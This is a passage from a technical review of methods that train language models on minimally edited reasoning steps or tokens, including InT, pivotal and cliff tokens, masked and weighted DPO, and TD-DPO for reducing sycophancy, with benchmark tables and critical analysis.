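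The instructions forbid revealing the answer, 2,026, and Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained it. This replacement passed the policy's own check, although it leaves little to do except add 1 to 2,025. Some replacements therefore both correct a mistake and supply the main idea of the solution.

### Continuing from the replacement

Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH that the policy had failed 128 times each. They had the policy continue from different starting points and counted the problems with at least one correct result.

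| Starting point | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Those steps and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| Those steps and a replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model with the reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

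(The success rates in the first four rows fit the problem counts only if each problem had about 128 continuations, though Yang and colleagues give the number as 32.)

Going back to just before the error barely helped, and starting again from the problem did slightly better. The gain came from the content of the replacement, most of which depended on the reference solution. Replacements the policy wrote without that solution led to only seven more solved problems than starting again.

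The researchers also compared replacements with hints taken from the first third of the reference solution. Continuing from the correct steps, the policy solved 11 of 176 problems with a hint, 18 with a replacement and 25 with both. But the researchers had selected these problems because the policy failed all 16 attempts at each one with a hint, which puts hints at a disadvantage.

### Which part of the solution to train on

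Yang and colleagues kept a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations from it reached the right answer. That left 1,076 of 4,048 problems. They then trained the policy by SFT on the correct opening and the replacement, and left out the continuation. If $s_t$ is step $t$, $m$ is the position of the first error and $\tilde{s}_m$ is the replacement, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InT}} = -\sum_{t<m} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{s}_m \mid x, s_{<m})$$

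InT therefore uses the edit as a demonstration. The wrong step doesn't appear in the loss, and there is no rejected answer.

A test on 235 problems from another collection, DeepScaleR, compared different choices of training text.

| Training text | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and replacement, filtered | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same without the filter | 196 | 5.06% |
| Opening left out | 162 | 2.87% |
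| Continuation added | 111 | 2.31% |

The model solved 40 fewer problems when training left out the opening. Yang and colleagues had expected this, because a policy that starts its solution differently may make other errors that the replacement doesn't fix. DPO on the same two solutions would not have reinforced the shared opening.

Adding the continuation led the model to solve 91 fewer problems. The researchers suggest that copying one correct ending narrows the range of solutions the policy explores. The continuation may also dilute the training signal from the replacement. Replacements are typically under 200 tokens long and whole solutions average nearly 7,000, so a replacement would make up less than 3% of the training text.

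Other methods keep the continuation. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes cutting a failed solution back to its last constructive paragraph, inserting a hint and letting the model continue, with further cuts if the model fails again. The training text runs to the end of the solution but leaves out the known error.

### Single steps, full rewrites and reference solutions

Yang and colleagues compared InT with SFT on three kinds of complete solution: reference solutions, solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and self-rewrites. For a self-rewrite, the policy receives the same failed attempt and reference solution as in InT, but rewrites the whole solution.

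Under the policy before training, the InT texts were the most likely per token, followed by the self-rewrites, DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the reference solutions. The trained models' results closely followed this order. SFT on the less likely texts also made the policy's choice of next token more random, which can hinder later reinforcement learning, while InT left it about as random as before.

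Yang and colleagues say the link between likelihood and results isn't necessarily causal, and there are other possible explanations. Most of an InT text is the policy's own opening, so the text's average likelihood is a poor measure of how likely the replacement is, just as an average over a whole image description is a poor measure of how likely the corrected words are. InT texts also stop at the replacement, while the rewrites run to the end, and the policy didn't write the DeepSeek-R1 and reference solutions.

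In an earlier experiment, the same much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote both the single replacement steps and the complete solutions used to train e3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the model trained on replacement steps solved 23.6% of unseen hard problems within eight attempts, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on complete solutions and 15.9% for the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were 29.65%, 27.38% and 27.73%, respectively.

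The replacement steps therefore helped even though the policy hadn't written them, which agrees with the experiments on image descriptions. However, the model trained on replacements was then trained by reinforcement learning on 64 hard problems, while the other two were trained on 1,216, including those 64, because they did badly with the small set alone.

### Benchmark results for InT

In the main experiment, every trained version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct went through 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The first two columns give the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and the next two give the percentage of problems solved within eight attempts.

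| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 25.08 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 31.96 |
| RL with hints | 16.89 | 47.27 | 33.34 | 22.23 | 29.93 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 | 21.18 |
| SFT on self-rewrites, then RL | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 | 28.71 |
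| InT, then RL | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 34.94 |

InT raised the mean by 9.9 points, but reinforcement learning alone raised it by 6.9, so the edits added about three points. Yang and colleagues report a larger lead, 5.5 points (33.72 against 28.26), because their averages include success on the training problems as a fifth score. The IMO-AnswerBench scores come from 40 hand-picked problems, and InT leads plain reinforcement learning there by less than one problem.

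The comparison with complete solutions is clearer. SFT on reference solutions left the policy worse than no training, even after reinforcement learning. Training on self-rewrites gave a lower mean than reinforcement learning alone, even though the same model wrote them with the same information it had for InT's replacements.

### Pivotal Token Search in phi-4

Microsoft had already trained a model on preference pairs made by editing a single token. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes the 14-billion-parameter model and the method, Pivotal Token Search. A pivotal token is one that sharply changes the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer.

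In one example, GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving a mathematics problem. Partway through a successful solution, it wrote the word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, and its chance of success jumped. Later it wrote "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12, and its chance of success fell, though it still reached the right answer.

If this solution were the chosen answer in an ordinary pair, DPO would reinforce both the harmful "(a)" and the helpful "negative". It reinforces less likely tokens more strongly, so "(a)" would get a push of 0.88 and "negative" only 0.69. It would also strongly reinforce many other unlikely tokens that had no effect on the outcome.

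The search for pivotal tokens estimates the chance of success at a given point by sampling many continuations and checking their answers. It compares the chances at the start and end of a stretch of text, and drops the stretch if they differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise it splits the stretch and tests each part, until it reaches single tokens. If the chance of success drops sharply once in a 400-token solution, about nine rounds of halving would find the drop.

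The shortcut can miss pivotal tokens. If the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5 within one stretch, the chance is the same at both ends, so the search stops there. Abdin and colleagues note that the method finds every pivotal token only if the chance moves almost entirely in one direction throughout the solution.

For each pivotal token, the question and the text up to that point become the prompt. The chosen answer is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected answer is a single token that lowers it. The researchers used only questions the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

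The rejected token is often not a mistake. In one pair, the two tokens lead to equally valid ways of clearing fractions from an equation, but the model succeeds more often with one of them. A human reviser would have no reason to replace the rejected token.

phi-4 went through SFT, then DPO on about 250,000 pairs, mostly from this search. A further round of DPO used about 850,000 pairs of complete answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows some of the results, including those for a model that skipped the pivotal-token round.

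| Benchmark | SFT | Pivotal tokens only | Complete answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard (chat, scored by a model) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
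| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Training on pairs of pivotal tokens helped more in mathematics, and training on pairs of complete answers helped more in chat. But the two sets of pairs also used different questions. The pivotal-token pairs came mostly from mathematics, question answering and programming, where the developers could check answers, so they would probably have helped more with reasoning even if they had contained complete answers.

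Pairs of single tokens have no shared ending to suppress, but likelihood displacement is still possible, as in Razin and colleagues' one-word answers.

### Cliff tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, developed the idea with a stricter test. They sampled 64 continuations after every token of a solution, rather than searching by halves. A cliff token is one that lowers the estimated chance of success by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error:

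$$\hat{p}_{t-1} - \hat{p}_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{t-1}(1-\hat{p}_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)}{64}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of continuations after token $t$ that reach the right answer. In practice, the minimum required drop is between 0.18 and 0.24.

The researchers then took failed solutions and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. On GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it. In the InT experiment, by contrast, going back before the error hardly helped. InT used problems that the policy had failed 128 times, whereas a cliff token can occur only where the model had a reasonable chance of success before it. Finding the right place to restart may be enough when a model could have solved the problem, but on harder problems the model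 also needs a better step.

A cliff token is not always the error, so a reviser looking for the first false statement would often edit a different place. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the arithmetic mistake, which the model later corrected. Of the solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still reached the right answer.

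Ko and colleagues trained on cliff tokens by pairing each one with alternatives at the same position that did not cause a drop. They compared this method, Cliff-DPO, with DPO on complete solutions and with cDPO, an earlier method that gives more weight to the tokens it estimates to be critical. The training problems came from GSM8K, another school-level set. The table gives mean accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, with the number of tokens the loss acted on in brackets.

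| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 33.6 | 56.7 |
| DPO on complete solutions | 69.7 (1,952,191) | 34.7 (2,264,627) | 57.4 (2,862,845) |
| cDPO | 71.8 (3,232,251) | 37.6 (7,264,379) | 60.6 (5,829,052) |
| Cliff-DPO | 71.2 (34,084) | 38.0 (62,152) | 61.8 (32,916) |

Cliff-DPO beat DPO on complete solutions for all three models while acting on less than 3% as many tokens. It performed about as well as cDPO, so this gain doesn't require single-token pairs.

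These Cliff-DPO results exclude cliff tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 99%. Training on only the excluded tokens improved accuracy less and lowered their average probability on other problems by at most 0.06 percentage points. The reduction was as large as 4.99 points for tokens the model was less sure of.

This is more direct evidence than the image experiments that DPO struggles with unlikely corrections, since every alternative to a token with 99% probability is improbable. Much of the difficulty arises because a small change $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 0.25$\delta$ at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.005$\delta$ at 0.995. Training would have to lower the token's logit by 5.3 relative to the others to reduce its probability from 0.995 to 0.5.

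The saving in training tokens also doesn't account for the compute needed to find them. Analysing 1,610 solutions took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 GPU-hours per solution, before any training.

### Preference pairs for single steps

A reviser can correct a step, which is a larger unit than a token, without thousands of trial continuations. Lai and colleagues introduced the basic method, Step-DPO, in 2024. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Step-DPO gives the model a problem and the correct steps so far, then trains it to prefer a correct next step to the incorrect one. Neither version continues past that step, so they share no later text that training could suppress. The earlier steps are part of the prompt and get no gradient, although InT's results suggest that reinforcing them can help.

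Later methods differ mainly in where the better step comes from. In *MDPO* (2025), GPT-4 finds and corrects the first calculation error in a solution, and the original and corrected steps form a pair. *MDPO* also builds pairs from complete solutions and from different continuations of a reliable opening. *GPO* (2025) samples both continuations from the policy at a critical step, without a reviser. It scored 1.1 to 6.7 points higher than DPO on complete solutions in all seven reported comparisons. The two largest gains, both from 20.00% to 26.67%, would be two extra problems on a 30-question test.

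*BOUND* (2026) also applies the idea to models that search for information. A teacher model corrects a search agent's next action. The correction becomes the chosen action, and the agent's original action becomes the rejected one. If the agent has correctly stopped to answer, its own action is the chosen one, and the rejected action is a plausible but unnecessary further search. The agent therefore sees examples of when to keep searching and when to stop.

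*EAVer* (2026) takes the same precaution with a model that checks facts. The reviser copies all of the model's reasoning and changes only the wrong verdicts. Of the 794 pairs, 405 change "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 do the reverse. If every edit had gone from "supported" to "unsupported", the model could have satisfied all the pairs by labeling every uncertain claim "unsupported".

### Training only on the edited tokens

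InT makes one edit per solution and needs a reference solution. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions for a different task, following instructions about how to reason, such as reasoning in Chinese or without commas. An editor (a script or GPT-5) finds the first violation and replaces as little as possible, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the whole solution complies. The edited stretches average fewer than two tokens.

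The loss raises the probability of only the edited tokens, and a KL penalty keeps the model, Qwen3-32B, close to its original behaviour on the text between them. The table shows how often the model's reasoning followed the kinds of instruction used in training and new kinds, and its accuracy on 400 olympiad problems without such instructions.

| Training | Trained instructions | New instructions | Olympiad problems |
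|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on GPT-5's complete answers | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning on compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| SFT on the complete edited solutions | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Edited tokens only, same solutions | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edited tokens only, new edits during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same solutions, but training on fewer than two tokens per edit more than doubled compliance. This agrees with InT's finding that training on the continuation dilutes or undoes the benefit of an edit. Training on GPT-5's complete answers also taught the model to follow the instructions well, but lowered its score on the olympiad problems by 18 points.

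InT did worse when the loss left out the opening, whereas this method leaves out everything except the edits. The KL penalty may explain the difference, since it also limits how much the model changes on the surrounding text. Without the penalty, the version trained on a fixed set of edits kept most of its compliance with the trained instructions, but its results varied more between runs and generalized less to new instructions. The tasks also differ, since one or two Chinese characters can switch a model into Chinese, while a stuck olympiad solution usually needs a new idea.

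Yakovleva and colleagues also write out a DPO version, with the edited tokens as the chosen text and the originals as the rejected, but leave testing it to future work.

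## Directing the training signal to the changed words

Yakovleva and colleagues raised the probability of the edited tokens alone, with no rejected text in the loss. A preference loss can also focus on the edit, because comparing the two answers in an edited pair shows which words changed. The losses in RLHF-V and BMC gave those words extra weight. Later methods ignore the shared words altogether, or protect words in the chosen answer to which the model assigns low probability.

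### Masks, weights and barriers

Plain DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in each answer. A more general version multiplies each token's log-ratio by a number $v_t$ first:

$$M_v = \sum_t v_t\,\rho(y_{w,t}) - \sum_t v_t\,\rho(y_{l,t})$$

Here $\rho(y_{w,t})$ is the log-ratio of token $t$ of the chosen answer, given the text before it, and $\rho(y_{l,t})$ is the same for the rejected answer. If every $v_t$ is 1, this is the ordinary DPO margin. A mask and a weighting differ only in the values of $v_t$:

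$$\text{mask: } v_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{changed}\\ 0 & \text{shared}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{weighting: } v_t = \begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{changed}} > 1 & \text{changed}\\ \alpha_{\text{shared}} < 1 & \text{shared}\end{cases}$$

A barrier leaves the margin alone and adds a penalty for improbable tokens in the chosen answer. In TAB-PO, the penalty is

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

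where $G$ is the set of chosen tokens to which the policy currently gives a probability below a threshold $\tau$. These tokens can still lose probability, but the penalty grows if they do.

The table applies each loss to the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney, home of the federal parliament" and its correction, which replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra". It uses $\beta = 0.1$, weights of 2 and 0.5, and a barrier with $\lambda = 0.5$ and threshold $\tau = 0.87$. "Canberra" starts at a probability of 0.125, and every other word in the chosen answer stays above the threshold.

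| Change during training | Plain DPO | Mask | Weights | DPO with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.733 |
| "Canberra" doubles in probability | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.626 | 1.352 |
| "parliament" halves in the Sydney sentence | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.676 | 1.699 |
| "Canberra" halves and "Sydney" falls to an eighth | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.564 | 2.013 |

With the mask, making "parliament" less likely no longer lowers the loss. But the last change halves the probability of the right word and still lowers the masked loss, so a mask doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Of the four losses, only the one with the barrier rises after that change.

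### Target-only DPO and its assumption

*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, the 2025 paper on target-only DPO, applies a mask to answers about images. A vision-language model answered questions about pictures from the Visual Genome dataset, and GPT-4 corrected the wrong answers. In one example, the model reads a clock as 11:20 and the corrected time is 15:26, so the loss compares only those two times.

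The paper also proves that preference learning stays equivalent when the loss leaves out the other words. The proof assumes that an answer's reward equals the reward for its target words, and consists of substituting one for the other. The assumption is reasonable in the clock example, since the rest of the sentence is the same and equally acceptable in both answers.

The assumption fails when a correction changes whether the surrounding words are true. Suppose a reviser changes "The capital is Sydney, the country's largest city" to "The capital is Canberra, the country's largest city". The unchanged ending is now false, and a loss restricted to the city's name can't penalise it. Plain DPO would do no better, since its loss rewards raising the probability of the false ending after "Canberra".

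Even when the assumption holds, the theorem is about rewards, not how the model changes during training. A mask is useful only if the masked and unmasked losses change the model differently at some step.

The full method has a second loss, which trains the model to give the correct answer a lower probability when a box covers the relevant object. Training with both losses lowered the CHAIR-S of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 66.8% to 20.1%. The masked text loss alone lowered it further, to 14.6%, and the image loss alone lowered it to 32.4%, but the combination did best on tests of general ability. The researchers did not report results for plain DPO on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much the mask contributed.

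Even when the loss was limited to a few words, training sometimes also affected the model's general performance. Qwen-VL-Chat hallucinated less after training (its CHAIR-S fell from 48.2% to 31.4%), but it scored lower on all four general tests. InternVL-2.5, a newer model, improved on all four.

When an answer contains several edits, the original and edited answers share the same preceding text only up to the first changed word. After that, the model is no longer comparing two ways to continue the same text. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) shows that comparing tokens in different contexts requires a correction for how good each context already is. If an earlier edit has already improved the chosen answer, the correction gives less credit to the next token. Calculating the correction exactly takes too much computation, so one version of the method estimates it with a small network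 attached to the model's last layer.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier token-level methods still fit one preference between two whole answers and only divide it among the tokens. A masked DPO loss does this too, and it gives every changed word equal credit, even if one edit fixed a serious error and another only replaced a word with a synonym.

### Near-identical structured records

Most of the text in TAB-PO's structured records does not affect whether a record is correct. Fodeh and colleagues estimate that the tokens that determine a record's score make up 20.0% of the text in their clinical dataset and 13.4% in SciERC, a public dataset for extracting information from scientific papers. Most of the rest is brackets, punctuation and repeated field names.

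They name two ways in which DPO goes wrong on near-identical records. In gradient dilution, part of each update goes to the brackets and field names after the first difference. In preferred-token erosion, a single correct token becomes less likely, a form of likelihood displacement that gains elsewhere in the answer can hide. Rare labels are especially vulnerable because the model often starts with low confidence in them.

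Token counts probably exaggerate the dilution, because DPO pushes only weakly on chosen tokens that already have a high probability. A model that has learned the format might give a closing bracket a probability of 0.999 and the correct label 0.5, and DPO would then push 500 times harder on the label. But when Fodeh and colleagues measured the gradients directly, a visible share still went to brackets and field names under DPO and its variants. TAB-PO directed more of the gradient to the tokens that matter.

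The errors inserted into the rejected records were chosen to resemble the policy's own. For 60% of the pairs, the researchers recorded which labels the model confused on held-out data and inserted wrong labels at matching frequencies. They also removed, added and wrongly linked records. The errors in the other 40% came from ambiguities that experts noticed while annotating. This partly answers the objection that inserted errors teach a model to avoid mistakes it doesn't make.

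The SciERC scores are F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds. The table gives the average change from SFT across the same six Llama and Qwen models as in the clinical experiment. Coreference means recognising that two phrases refer to the same thing.

| Training | Relations between terms | Coreference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.6 | +1.5 |
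| DPO-Positive | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| TAB-PO | +7.9 | +10.1 |

The barrier seems to matter more than token weighting. Fodeh and colleagues tested a version of TAB-PO that gave important tokens extra weight on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The extra weight raised the score for the most detailed clinical labels by 1.5 points and every other score by less than one. Reducing the barrier's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the average score by about one point on each dataset.

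### Sycophancy in therapy dialogues

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) try to reduce sycophancy in Chinese-language therapy dialogues with autistic children, where praising a wrong answer may reinforce the mistake. They reason that the sycophantic part of a response is often short, so training should concentrate on that part.

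To build the pairs, GPT-4.1 replaced children's replies in existing conversations with ones that contained a factual error or evaded the question. A model trained on therapy dialogues then responded. If its response was sycophantic, GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few changes as possible, and the corrected version became the chosen answer. If the response was good, it became the chosen answer, and GPT-4.1 edited a copy to make it sycophantic. An expert removed about 9% of the pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

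The edits were small, but they changed much of each response because the responses were also short. Chosen responses averaged 16 characters and rejected ones 13, and the two were only 37% similar by edit distance. GPT-4o marked the sycophantic part of 503 responses, and the marked part averaged 43% of the text. These pairs therefore test one-word corrections less well than the method's name, token-level difference DPO, might suggest.

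The table gives the percentage of test responses that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and corrects for length. ConfPO trains only on tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, and OTPO gives more weight to parts of the two answers that are similar in meaning.

| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
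| SFT on therapy dialogues | 61.0 | 63.7 | 58.2 |
| Further SFT on chosen responses | 67.0 | 73.6 | 68.1 |
| ConfPO | 73.1 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | 83.0 | 80.2 | 77.5 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 79.7 | 86.8 |
| OTPO | 78.6 | 79.7 | 90.1 |
| TD-DPO | 88.5 | 89.0 | 92.3 |

A human expert's ratings were similar, with TD-DPO scoring between 89% and 93% on all three models. SFT on the chosen responses helped much less than DPO on the same pairs, so contrasting them with the sycophantic versions helped here.

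Plain DPO had the serious side effect that the model could repeat itself instead of ending its response. In one test, a child says that excavators have wings. The SFT model agrees, while the DPO model corrects the child but then asks "What type of machine is it?" over and over. Lai and colleagues found that DPO had lowered the probability of ending the response where the reference answer ends. If the end marker counts towards the loss, it is one of the shared tokens after the edit, and DPO tends to make those less likely. The Llama Team had seen similar failures.

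TD-DPO gives changed words a weight of 2 and shared words a weight of 0.5, but only in the rejected response. Words in a shared opening then get a full push up from the chosen response and half a push down from the rejected one. The two pushes no longer cancel, so training reinforces those words. Weighting only the chosen response suppresses them instead. Lai and colleagues tested both versions, a symmetric version and a strict mask on Qwen2.5-7B. Repetition is the percentage of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one.

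| Loss | Net weight on shared opening | Free of sycophancy | Average tokens | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| Weights on rejected response (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.33% |
| Weights on both responses | 0 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Weights on chosen response | −0.5 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.28% |
| Strict mask on both responses | 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.45% |

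The version that reinforces the shared opening did best, and the one that suppresses it did worst. The shared ending follows the same pattern. In the Canberra example, the net push on "parliament" is −0.2 under plain DPO, −0.05 with weights on the rejected response, and −0.25 with weights on the chosen one. Lai and colleagues also measured how far each weighted version moved the model's predictions from those of the SFT model. The weighted versions changed predictions at edited words by about the same amount, but at shared words TD-DPO changed them least and the chosen-only version changed them most.

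The strict mask produced only two fewer sycophantic responses out of 182 than plain DPO, but it removed most of the repetition. TD-DPO produced eight fewer sycophantic responses than the strict mask. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reinforcing the good text that the original and edited responses share, as in InT, where leaving the correct opening out of the loss made the results worse.

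### Finding the important words without an edit

ConfPO's weak results suggest that low probability is a poor guide to which words matter. In the therapy pairs, changed words had an average probability of 0.39 and shared words 0.61, but the ranges overlapped widely, and the model was almost certain to write some of the sycophantic words. The words ConfPO selected matched the changed words only slightly better than a random selection of the same size, with an F1 of 0.63 against 0.59.

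*T-REG* (2024) describes another way to score tokens when no edit marks them. The reference model receives an existing answer with two different instructions, one to improve it and one to make it worse. A token's reward is positive if the token is more likely under the first instruction and negative if it is more likely under the second. The rewards range from −0.5 to 0.5 and serve as an additional term in preference training. The method needs no second model, but it can only find faults that the model associates with a worse answer. For example, if the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the method might reward "Sydney".

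### Corrections in both directions

A mask controls which words the loss acts on, but a narrow set of corrections can still teach too broad a rule. *EAVer* therefore uses corrections in both directions, although the aim was for its fact-checking model to accept fewer false claims. Without training, Qwen3-8B accepted 89% of the unsupported claims in the main test.

The developers first trained the model on 1,447 demonstrations of searching for evidence and checking claims. They then selected new cases in which the model had found enough evidence but still reached a wrong verdict. The reviser corrected each wrong verdict in both places it appeared, after the evidence and in a final list.

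The loss covers only the verdict words, "supported" and "unsupported", including those the reviser left unchanged. A completion contains about 20 verdicts on average. The rest of the text stays in the model's context, so a verdict can still depend on the evidence.

Suppose each of the 794 pairs has one corrected verdict, and the model shifts towards "unsupported" on every pair, changing each margin by $c$. The margin improves by $c$ in the 405 pairs corrected to "unsupported" and worsens by $c$ in the other 389, so the average gain is only 0.02$c$. If all the corrections were to "unsupported", the average gain would be $c$. To lower the loss substantially, the model has to use the evidence to tell the cases apart.

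DPO on these pairs lowered the rate of accepting unsupported claims for all three models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 38.5% to 34.2%, while macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, rose from 71.8 to 72.3. The developers conclude that the model got better at rejecting unsupported claims and did not merely become more likely to reject claims in general. It could have done both. If about 70% of the test claims were supported, as in the demonstrations, these scores imply that the model also wrongly rejected about two more of every 100 supported claims.

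The ablations on Qwen3-8B tested how the model searches. The full system had a macro-F1 of 74.1 on a second benchmark and made 4.1 searches per answer.

| Feature removed | Macro-F1 | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 4.1 |
| Grouping related claims | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Searching only when unsure | 72.2 | 7.7 |
| Reusing notes on evidence | 72.4 | 5.7 |

The developers did not try training with corrections in only one direction or training without the mask, so the case for correcting in both directions and using the mask rests on the argument about incentives.

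The therapy pairs lack this balance. The child is always wrong or evasive, and the chosen response never goes along with the error or evasion. A model that never agreed with a child would get a perfect score on the sycophancy test. In a broader evaluation, Lai and colleagues had clinicians rate 50 simulated conversations with each model. TD-DPO had the best overall score, so it had probably not become indiscriminately negative. However, they did not report how often each model rejected a correct answer.

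### What else the model learns

The chosen responses in the therapy data were 27% longer than the rejected ones, so a model could easily learn to favor length itself. DPO on these pairs did lengthen responses, from 9.5 tokens to 17.8. Responses also grew longer in therapy dialogues without planted errors, from an average of 10.3 tokens to 19.3.

Another result suggests that damage to the model's ability to stop explains most of the extra length better than a learned preference for longer answers does. When GPT-4.1 no longer had to keep its edits small, the chosen responses became 50% longer than the rejected ones, but the DPO model's responses to the planted errors grew only from 17.8 tokens to 19.2. The unrestricted edits also reduced sycophancy less, by 2.7 points under DPO and 4.4 points under TD-DPO.

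The choice of reviser mattered more. With edits by GPT-4.1, 92.3% of TD-DPO's responses were free of sycophancy, compared with 89.6% for edits by DeepSeek-V3 and 85.7% for edits by Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4.1 may be the best editor of the three. But it also wrote the children's misleading replies and judged the results, so the trained model may have improved partly by learning to write the kind of response that GPT-4.1 scores well.

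It is harder to tell whether a model applies a correction in situations unlike those it trained on. Lai and colleagues report that TD-DPO transfers to multiple-choice questions in which a user suggests an answer that may be right or wrong, but they trained new models on 90% of that dataset and tested them on the rest. TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy, against 70.8% for DPO, a difference of about seven questions. This shows that the loss works on other data, including data where agreeing is sometimes right, but not that therapy corrections make a model less sycophantic elsewhere.

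Yakovleva and colleagues provide more direct evidence of transfer, since training on their edits also made the model follow new kinds of instruction. The version trained on edits made during training followed the trained instructions best, but it generalised only half as well as the version trained on a fixed set of edits.
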